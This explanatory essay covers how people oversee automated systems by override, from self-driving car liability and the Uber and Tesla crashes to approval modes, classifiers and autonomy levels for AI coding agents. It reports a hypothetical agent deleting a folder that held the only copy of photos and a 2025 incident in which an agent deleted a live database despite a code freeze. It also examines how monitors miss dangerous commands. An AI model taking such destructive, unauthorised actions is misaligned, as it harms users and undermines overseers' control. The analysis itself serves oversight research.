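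The British immunity covers little beyond driving. The user-in-charge can still break the law by being drunk or unlicensed, parking illegally, failing to pay a toll, or tampering with the equipment so that the system works where it shouldn't. To claim the immunity, she also has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the time allowed had not run out.

A company takes on the responsibility that the driver no longer has. The law firm SHMA explains that every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, named in a public register, that is responsible for how the car drives. Another firm, Shoosmiths, describes this company as primarily responsible for offences while the system is on. In practice, this mostly means that regulators can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation, not that anyone goes to prison.

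| Rule | What the driver must do | When she answers for the driving | Who else may answer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver responsible throughout | Watch the road all the time | Always | The manufacturer, if the product was defective | The normal rule for level 2 cars |
| Germany's 2017 law | Stay alert enough to take over | If she delays culpably after a request or misses an obvious need | The car's keeper, the manufacturer | In force since June 2017 |
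| Britain's 2024 Act | Take over before the time allowed runs out | After that time, with exceptions | The authorised company | Passed in May 2024; full implementation planned for the second half of 2027 |

The August 2024 text of the British Act marks the immunity as not yet in force. No British driver can rely on it today unless ministers have brought it into force earlier than they announced in 2025.

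### A crash three seconds after the request

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 100 km/h while the driver reads a book. The car detects roadworks and issues a takeover request. Three seconds and 83 metres later, it drifts across a worn lane marking and hits a maintenance van, injuring a worker. The driver has looked up but hasn't touched the wheel.

If the car is level 2, the request makes almost no difference. She should have been watching from the start, so a court would probably find her negligent for reading, and she might face prosecution too. The worker could also sue the manufacturer, but would have to show that something was wrong with the product.

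Under the German rule, reading was lawful if she could still respond. Her three-second delay is about average for a takeover in experiments, so it would be hard to call it culpable. A prosecutor might have a stronger case arguing that she should have taken over before the request. Other drivers sounding their horns, or a sudden stop for no reason, would probably have made the need to take over obvious. A row of warning signs is a harder case, since a driver who is allowed to read a book can hardly be expected to read the signs as well.

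The injured worker can be compensated before it is settled who is ultimately responsible. In Germany, according to a 2026 Bundestag paper, the car's keeper is liable even without fault. The driver is liable only if she is at fault, but the law presumes she is unless she proves otherwise. In most crashes the keeper's insurer pays and may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

Under the British Act, the driver would be immune if the car had allowed her, say, ten seconds to take over. The authorised company would answer to the regulator for the drift. If the crash came at 12 seconds, she would have lost her immunity, unless the car caused the crash by failing to slow down or stop as its authorisation required. Compensation would fall under a separate 2018 law, which has the insurer pay first.

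Now suppose she grabs the wheel after two and a half seconds and swerves into the van. In Britain, she stops being the user-in-charge when she takes control. For offences that result from something the car did earlier, she stays immune only if she drives as well as a careful and competent driver could in the circumstances. A court should allow for the fact that she was reading a moment before, but she is still in a weaker legal position than if she had done nothing.

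Britain's fixed limit creates an awkward incentive, because a driver who sees the van with eight seconds left gains nothing in criminal law by helping, although she has her own safety to think of. Under the German rule, her liability depends on what she could reasonably have done, which avoids this problem, but she can't know in advance how a judge will decide. The British limit is easier to apply, provided that the car can drive safely until the limit expires. If it can't, the car could hit the worker and the Act would still protect her from prosecution.

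### Germany's technical supervisor

A driverless car has nobody inside to receive a takeover request. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), a bill from the German government, proposed bringing such cars into regular operation. The resulting Act took effect that July and requires each car to have a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off its driving system and approve manoeuvres from a distance.

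If the car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it stops and sends her a proposed manoeuvre with the data she needs to judge it. The statute requires her to assess the proposal and approve it if it endangers nobody. She must also switch off the driving system when the car signals that this is necessary. She must evaluate the car's reports on its own condition and take any steps that safety requires. If the car puts itself into a safe state, usually by stopping, she must contact the passengers immediately.

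She doesn't have to watch the car continuously, so she supervises it in a narrower sense than the sailor beside a Phalanx does. She is in the loop for unusual manoeuvres because they wait for her approval, but during ordinary driving she mainly reacts to the car's signals. If she never looks at a particular car between signals, she is out of the loop while it drives, even though she could switch it off.

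German law also covers failures that most of the weapons rules don't address. The car must stop safely on its own if it loses its radio link or someone gains unauthorised access to it. It must check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders and refuse any that would endanger people. However, the statute doesn't limit how many cars one person can supervise, so a city-wide power cut could leave a supervisor with a queue like the one Waymo's staff faced in San Francisco.

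A supervisor who approves a manoeuvre that the data showed to be dangerous can be liable for her own negligence. Because she isn't the driver, she isn't presumed to be at fault as a driver would be, and a victim would have to prove her mistake. The keeper is liable even without being at fault, must make sure that somebody performs the supervisor's tasks, and must have insurance that covers her. A company can't escape its own liability by showing that the supervisor was careless.

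Kleemann and Arzt (2021), two critics of the law, observe in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland* that its duties fall mainly on keepers, and that a private person who wanted such a car for her own use could hardly fulfil them. That is a real limitation for private buyers, but the duties make sense for a robotaxi fleet, whose owner can hire supervisors and inspect the vehicles. Britain's Act divides responsibility in a similar way. In addition to an authorised company, driverless cars will need a licensed operator to oversee them.

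### The death of Elaine Herzberg

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. Uber had modified the car, a Volvo, to drive itself on mapped routes and employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit at the wheel, watch the road and intervene. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes when it hit Herzberg.

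In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and footage from a camera pointed at Vasquez.

| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and the system classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
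| 5.2 to 2.7 | The system switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | It classes her as a bicycle, at first standing still, then travelling in the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | It classes her as "other", partly in its lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | It recognises that a collision is imminent and holds back its braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
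| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | It returns control as she takes the wheel | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | It hits Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The car detected Herzberg early enough but never correctly predicted her path. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's staff had encountered such people on the road, and its operator training course covered them.

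Uber built in the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to act, but the system didn't alert her when the pause began. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not if it would merely reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

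So the arrangement depended on Vasquez seeing the danger without help. She had looked down towards the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the final three minutes. Her phone account was streaming a television programme throughout. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its logs showed no such activity. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at a work messaging app on a company phone while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

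The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. The operator therefore had a real chance to override the car, though two seconds would have left little time. The alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any human to save her.

The investigators named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They also cited Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with automation complacency, as well as Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second employee from each car. Cameras could show whether operators used their phones, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. When they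 did, they found violations, and between April 2017 and February 2018 the company retrained nine operators and dismissed nine others for using phones. Nobody had reviewed recordings of Vasquez, who had completed the route 73 times.

The same NTSB report concludes that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, yet it names one such person as the probable cause. The agency uses "probable cause" to identify what would most directly have prevented the crash, not who deserves blame or punishment. US law also bars its reports from lawsuits for damages over the accident.

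Prosecutors did have to answer that question. Sheila Polk, the attorney for a neighbouring county, took the case because the local office had previously worked with Uber. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, without giving reasons, and recommended expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen. Fortune (2019) reported that the company had already settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme.

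Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR, the prosecutor said that she had "one job and one job only", while her lawyer argued that a crash was only a matter of time because Uber had sent her out alone.

Both had a point. Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone fits the outcome better than Vasquez's conduct, because she could probably have prevented the death by looking up. But it seems hard to defend holding only her criminally responsible, when the company had designed a car that relied on her constant attention and then removed the colleague and the checks that might have kept her attentive. After the crash, Uber restored the second person and installed a camera that alerted the operator and her supervisor within seconds if she looked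 away. Britain's immunity wouldn't have helped Vasquez, since it covers only authorised systems and her job was to watch an unfinished one.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was seriously injured.

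McGee admitted that he hadn't been driving safely. Tesla argued that this ended the matter, but in June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom ruled that his fault didn't automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). She dismissed claims of a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation, but let the jury consider whether Tesla had designed the car badly and failed to warn drivers. The warnings were in a manual on the car's touchscreen, where drivers might struggle to find them.

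In August 2025 the jury held McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports that the jurors valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla owed only its share:

0.33 × ($59 million + $70 million) = $42.6 million.

The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. McGee was not a defendant, so the verdict didn't require him to pay the rest of the compensation. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer in Tesla's position would owe the victims the full compensation.

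Tesla had refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million, much less than the eventual award, although it had settled many similar cases (Fortune, 2025). After the verdict, it asked for a new trial or a smaller award. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Carrier Management, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026).

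The appeal depends largely on what a manufacturer owes a driver who misuses its product. The plaintiffs said the car should have blocked Autopilot on roads like this one, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and braked automatically for hazards outside the lane. In a brief supporting Tesla, *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce answers that these features weren't standard in 2019, that no car of that year would have prevented the crash, and that braking for objects beside the road could cause collisions by stopping the car for imaginary threats. The Chamber also stresses that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's assistance.

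The Chamber represents businesses and wants Tesla to win, but its argument about the accelerator is strong, because a driver who is pressing the pedal is controlling the car's speed as well as supervising it badly. The objection that other cars lacked the features is weaker, because Florida courts can find a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Inattention was certainly foreseeable. In 2017, after a fatal Autopilot crash, the NTSB had urged six manufacturers, including Tesla, to find better ways of sensing whether drivers were paying attention.

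The Chamber also objects that the punitive damages are nearly five times the compensation. That is correct for the $42.6 million Tesla owed, but the punitive damages are only about one and a half times the full $129 million loss. The appeal judges could reduce them and still uphold the finding of fault.

### Whom people blame

Ordinary people's intuitions about blame matter because juries divide the fault. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver, who normally controlled it, and a secondary driver, who could override the primary one. The researchers varied whether a human or a machine held each role.

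In some stories, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver wrongly overrode it, so only the secondary driver made a mistake. In others, the primary driver was heading for a pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to step in, so both made mistakes. Participants then judged how much blame each driver deserved.

When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. But when a human and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. The Tempe crash fits the second case quite well, since the machine was the primary driver and the human failed to override it.

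Awad and colleagues concluded that the public may react too weakly to faults in automated cars, so leaving safety standards to juries could fail. They suggested that national rules might work better. The worry is reasonable, but the study's participants read a short story and didn't hear weeks of evidence about a company's decisions or set damages, as jurors may.

The Benavides verdict can support either side. The jury assigned the human twice as much fault as the manufacturer, which fits the experiment, but McGee's conduct might explain that without any bias. The same jury also imposed heavy punitive damages on the manufacturer. A bias toward blaming the human needn't lead to a light penalty for the manufacturer, at least where the law permits punitive damages and the company refuses to settle.

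### What other supervised systems could borrow

Britain's takeover period is useful wherever a machine can detect when it has reached its limits and stay safe while it waits. A warehouse robot could stop, call a supervisor and give her a minute to respond, and the employer could agree in advance not to blame her for anything that happened before the minute was up. Such a rule would also discourage designers from sounding a late alarm just to pass the blame, because an alert like Uber's, 0.2 seconds before impact, would not shift any blame to the person.

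The rule wouldn't suit a ship's gun, which can't guarantee a safe ten seconds, and it can't cover faults the machine doesn't detect. If it were the only rule, an employee paid to watch a screen could sleep until the alarm rang. Uber's operators needed a duty to watch, and the company needed a duty to give them a job that people can do.

Recorded data would transfer more easily. A German level 3 car must store the time and its position whenever control passes between the driver and the system, when it requests a takeover and when a technical fault occurs. The keeper must have the data given to victims who need it to pursue or resist a claim. Without such a log, nobody could tell whether the driver in the invented crash had three seconds or twelve to take over, and a British driver might be unable to prove her immunity.

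The Benavides case shows why it matters who holds such records. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of losing or hiding data and video from just before the crash. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake and hadn't thought it had the material. For supervisors at a desk, a good log would also need to show what was on the screen and how many other alerts were waiting. An employer would have to justify that much surveillance, but without it, a supervisor's memory would be weighed against the company's account.

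Naming a responsible company in advance spares victims a long search. The Benavides family waited more than six years for a verdict that assigned Tesla a share of the fault, and the appeal has prolonged the case. But naming a company achieves little by itself. Everyone knew which company had built the Tempe car, written its software and hired its operator, and prosecutors still charged only the operator. Britain's register should do better because it also makes the named company responsible for how the car drives, a duty that a regulator can enforce without first proving that an individual was careless. Where several firms supply parts of a system, somebody would have to decide before the system goes into use which of them takes on that duty.

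## How does supervision by override work for AI agents?

The user of an AI agent can approve each action before it happens, or let the agent act and stop it if something looks wrong. People tend to move from approving each action to letting the agent act as they gain experience. When the agent waits for approval, they have as long as they like to object, but many stop reading the requests. Letting it act takes less of their attention, but stopping it can't recall an email or restore a file that has no backup. Good data now exist on how often people approve and interrupt agents, but not on how many harmful actions they catch while an agent runs freely.

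### One task under two settings

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to correct a discount calculation and tell the sales team when it finishes. The agent edits a pricing file and runs the shop's tests. It then deletes a folder that looks out of date but holds the only copy of next season's product photos, uploads the new code to a repository that several companies share, and emails the sales team.

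Under step-by-step approval, the agent waits before each of these actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked this way by default on most plans until August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it asked before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The developer sees the proposed edit or command and approves or rejects it. If she goes to lunch, the agent waits until she returns. But the deletion command shows only the folder's name, so she has to open the folder, or remember what is in it, to realise the command is a mistake.

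Under automatic approval, the same actions scroll past while the agent works, and the user can interrupt it at any time. In Claude Code, she can also press Shift+Tab to return to manual approval, and a status bar shows the current setting. But deleting a folder may take less than a second. By the time she has read the line, the photos are gone, and she can prevent only the upload and the email.

| The agent's action | Step-by-step approval | Automatic approval | Can she undo it? |
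|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the pricing file | Waits | Goes ahead | Yes |
| Runs the tests | Waits | Goes ahead | Usually nothing to undo |
| Deletes the folder with a shell command | Waits | Goes ahead | Only from a backup |
| Uploads the code | Waits | Goes ahead | She can remove it, but not copies that others have made |
| Emails the sales team | Waits | Goes ahead | Not once someone has read it |

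Claude Code can rewind files to an earlier state, which addresses the case in the first row. But Anthropic warns that rewinding restores only files the agent edited directly, not those changed by a shell command. A developer using rewind could therefore undo a badly written line of code but not recover the photos.

Claude Code also has a setting between these two, called auto mode. A program called a classifier checks each action before it happens and either allows or blocks it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on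 most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

In auto mode, a program instead of a person decides whether actions can proceed. The developer is on the loop if she is watching and out of the loop otherwise.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the most detailed account of how people supervise agents. It covers Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, along with 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message.

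Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Someone who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent work without approval interrupts when the work goes wrong. That is plausible, but the pattern could have other causes. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The default settings at the time also made newcomers more likely to approve actions manually. People who never came to trust the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, so the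 experienced group could consist largely of people who trusted it from the start.

Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical information or a correction, which was the reason in 32 percent of cases. In 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help to continue alone. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but stopping a dangerous action isn't among the five most common reasons Anthropic lists. The interruption rate therefore shows that many users are paying some attention, but not how many dangerous actions they noticed or missed.

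Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. In 35 percent of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11 percent it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. Like the takeover requests of a level 3 car, these stops depend on the system detecting that it needs help. An agent that has wrongly classified the photo folder as out of date has no reason to ask about it. Anthropic cautions that the agent may also ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

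Most turns were short enough for a user to watch in full, with a median of about 45 seconds. But the cutoff for the longest 0.1 percent of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling somewhat. Few people will watch a screen closely for 45 minutes.

Among the customers' own agents, 80 percent of tool calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, and 73 percent seemed to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8 percent of actions, about 8,000 in the sample, appeared to be irreversible ones, such as emailing a customer. People were involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones, probably because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

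These figures have several weaknesses. Claude classified the tool calls and sometimes detected human involvement that wasn't there, so Anthropic treats the figures for involvement as upper limits. The company couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test, or whether a customer reviewed the work later. It also couldn't link separate calls into whole tasks. All the data come from one company's models, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can test an agent's work more easily than in law or medicine.

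### What people miss when they approve each step

According to newer figures that Anthropic published in August 2026, users approved 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests but rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

An approval rate of 97 percent doesn't prove that people are careless. If one command in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of all commands. To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's response. The dangerous command didn't run even if the tester approved it.

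Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The totals, together with the cases in which the two disagreed, give the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the classifier's and the tester's approval would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier allowed. Some commands therefore seem to have been hard for both to judge.

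Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expresses this kind of overlap with a formula from older research on software reliability:

chance that both miss = (chance the first misses × chance the second misses) + covariance.

The covariance is zero if the two checkers' mistakes are unrelated, and positive if they tend to miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment, the chance that both missed was 10.4 percent; it would have been 9.5 percent if their mistakes had been unrelated. The overlap is small here, mostly because the testers missed so much. Ghanem worries more about one AI model checking another, since models trained on similar data may miss the same things. A company that uses a classifier to supervise its agent should therefore measure how often the two fail together.

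The experiment is strong evidence against relying on step-by-step approval, but it has limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something. Anthropic has an interest in the result, because auto mode makes its product more convenient, and it doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked by mistake. The testers were also in the loop, answering one request at a time, so the results don't show how well a person on the loop notices a bad action among hundreds that go ahead.

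Evidence from real sessions is harder to interpret because users chose their own settings. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. If users switch to manual approval for their riskiest work, more harm would occur in manual sessions even if both methods worked equally well.

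Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. But he points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got through. He is more concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned a test in which none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, even without the extra safeguards, an average of only 0.09 percent succeeded against its latest models, so the test is stronger evidence about the models than about auto mode. Willison wants independent confirmation, and would rather keep agents away from any data or tools that could do harm.

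### Do agents wear down the people who supervise them?

Besides the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, Mitchell and colleagues point to the load on an AI agent's user, who must pursue her own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them. As approval requests pile up, she develops approval fatigue, meaning she stops paying close attention to what she approves.

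Approval fatigue now has direct support. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The decline might not be fatigue in the ordinary sense, though, because a tester who has seen 50 harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

A decline within one session also doesn't show that people lose skills over months. Mitchell and colleagues base that claim on research into other tools and on developers' own accounts of feeling distant from code they must review. They fear a feedback loop in which careless approvals shape later models, but this is still an inference.

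The opposing view is that people learn to supervise by exception, which means they stop examining routine actions and save their attention for the ones that matter. Developers rejected 39 percent of plans and 3 percent of individual requests, which fits this view because their judgement can affect the work most at the planning stage.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how people at three companies supervise their agents, based on interviews. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to. When the agent reviews a colleague's code for him, he switches to manual approval and reads each review before it goes out. Chad Kunsman, who manages cloud systems at the software company Gusto, verifies every action by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health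 doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people.

Anthropic published these interviews to promote auto mode, so they are unlikely to include its failures. But the three men sensibly keep manual approval for actions that affect other people or would be hard to reverse. For the online shop, that would have meant approving the email by hand. The deletion is a harder case, because the developer didn't know the folder mattered.

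Mitchell and colleagues anticipate the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions the user is supposed to authorise. They also argue that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The first reply is stronger, because a user can usually look again after misjudging a search result but may not be able to correct a mistake about an agent's command.

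Both sides could be right about different parts of supervision. People seem to be bad at answering a long series of similar requests and better at judging a plan or choosing which actions need their approval. That is a reason to send them fewer, more important requests. But it doesn't show that experienced users catch rare dangerous actions when approval is automatic, and the case for supervising by exception depends most on that.

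Some of these users also aren't supervising while the agent works. Zhou once started an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and left him three proposed code changes to review in the morning. By the definitions used for weapons, he was out of the loop all night. That can be safe if the agent can only propose changes, but the protection then comes from limits on the agent and his decision the next day whether to accept its changes, not from his ability to stop it.

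### Which actions should an agent take alone?

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by the role left to the user. It treats autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, so developers can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action.

| The user's role | What the user does | If the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|
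| Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request | The agent takes no action |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The agent continues with its own share |
| Consultant | Gives direction and feedback, and can pause the agent | The agent continues until it needs an answer |
| Approver | Resolves problems and signs off on consequential actions | Routine actions go ahead; the others wait |
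| Observer | Reads the logs and can shut everything down | The agent carries on |

The observer described by Feng and colleagues is on the loop if she reads the logs while the agent works. Her only override is an emergency switch that ends all the agent's activity, so she can't correct the agent or stop just one part of its work. Because a mistaken stop would halt everything, she may wait for more evidence than she should. A Claude Code user in auto mode has more control, since she can interrupt the agent, correct it and let it continue.

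Lowering an agent's autonomy level doesn't always make it much safer. Feng and colleagues consider an agent that can earn money by itself about as risky as one that needs only a simple approval to do so. They suggest that an independent body could certify the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or setting, because a new tool can change how the agent interacts with its user.

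Unlike Feng and colleagues, who grade whole agents, Ghanem grades individual actions on a scale from manual work to full autonomy. At the level he calls "on the loop", the agent acts alone within limits a person approved in advance, which allow only reversible actions with limited consequences. The supervisor can veto or halt actions in real time and audits a sample afterwards. In the developer's task, editing the pricing file and running the tests would qualify. Sending the email wouldn't, nor would deleting the folder unless the shop had a backup.

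Ghanem's detailed rule is looser than this definition because it allows some actions that nobody can undo. It permits on-the-loop operation when a decision is needed faster than a person could review it and the action is either reversible or verifiable. An action is verifiable if an independent check exists, such as automated tests.

It also allows actions that happen too fast for the supervisor to judge, even though the definition gives her a real-time veto. This is consistent only if the veto is meant to stop the next action and something else repairs the first. An undo function can repair an action but a test can't, so an irreversible action that the test wrongly passes has no remedy. The stricter definition is therefore safer to apply.

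Singapore's government launched a framework for AI agents in January 2026, which MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. The current version, the Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), says that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale. It recommends requiring human approval at selected points, including for high-stakes and irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything the user has chosen to approve personally, such as purchases above a certain amount.

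IMDA also says that an agent should be denied permission by default when its supervisor is unreachable, a case most of the weapons rules leave open. With the developer at lunch, the riskiest steps of an automatic session would again have to wait for her approval.

One of IMDA's examples is CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent. It reads files without asking but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. Approval for a shell command can be permanent for a project or a type of command. CodeBuddy describes complicated commands in plain language, and asks again if a command the user has already allowed looks suspicious. Permanent approvals reduce the number of requests, but the user no longer reviews each command they cover and relies on the software to flag dangerous ones.

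To check whether supervisors are still paying attention, IMDA suggests tracking how often they reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate is hard to interpret alone, because it may mean that supervisors approve actions without checking them or that the agent performs well. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the agent's work to see which ones the supervisor misses, much as airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images. They warn that employers could misuse such monitoring to judge staff performance.

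### How guidance divides responsibility

Three parties may have contributed to the loss of the photos. The developer using the agent let it run, the shop that deployed it allowed its staff to use automatic approval, and the AI company that developed the model built the agent and its safeguards.

IMDA focuses on the deployer. It holds that organisations and people remain accountable for what their agents do, however independently the agents act. Within an organisation, leaders should set the permitted uses and the limits on data access. Product teams should test and monitor the agent, and security teams should set basic protections. Users should attend training, follow the rules and report problems. Under this division, the shop's managers should have decided whether an agent could delete files that had no backup before any developer had to watch for such deletions.

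IMDA leaves companies to settle much between themselves by contract. It advises deployers to check their contracts' terms on security, performance guarantees and data protection, and to reconsider whether the agent is worth the risk if they find gaps. This is practical for a bank with lawyers, but a small shop can seldom negotiate with a large AI company and may have to accept its terms or go elsewhere.

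Mitchell and colleagues note that AI companies warn users about mistakes and tell them to check important information, but offer few tools for doing so effectively. They conclude that the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users. Kunsman seems to accept this. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he told Vorwerck.

Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. But paid testers in an experiment missed 86 percent of dangerous commands, which is reason to doubt that such a review is enough. The advice may still be right, because an engineer working on her own company's systems knows more and has more to lose than a paid tester. However, a company that relied on her review to shift blame to her would be expecting her to do something its own testers mostly failed to do.

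Ghanem offers a better division into three roles: an operator who approves individual actions, a supervisor who monitors the agent and can halt it, and an accountable owner who sets the limits and answers for the outcome, however autonomous the agent is. An operator without enough time or information doesn't count as oversight. Under this scheme, the owner couldn't blame the developer merely because the developer had a stop button. Whether a court would agree depends on general liability law, which none of this guidance changes.

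Baum and colleagues add a way to work out which party failed. When people supervise mainly by setting rules in advance, supervision can fail at four points: specification, translation, compliance and inspection. In the shop, perhaps nobody made a rule to protect the photos (specification). Perhaps someone did, but the software's settings didn't express it properly (translation) or the agent broke it (compliance). Or perhaps an earlier log showed the agent deleting useful folders and nobody read it (inspection). The shop would probably have to answer for failures of specification and inspection, while the AI company might share responsibility for the other two.

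### Will the agent accept being stopped?

An override works only if the system obeys it. A Phalanx gun can't rewire its own manual override, but a coding agent may be able to change the files, programs and settings that its supervisor relies on.

Telling an agent not to do something is much weaker than making it impossible. Anthropic explains that the surrounding program, not the AI model, enforces Claude Code's permission rules. A user's written instructions affect what the model tries to do, but not what the program allows. Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which an agent on a coding platform deleted a live database even though its user had declared a freeze on changes. The data survived because the platform had kept a snapshot. The company responded by separating the agent from live data, improving the undo function and adding a planning-only mode.

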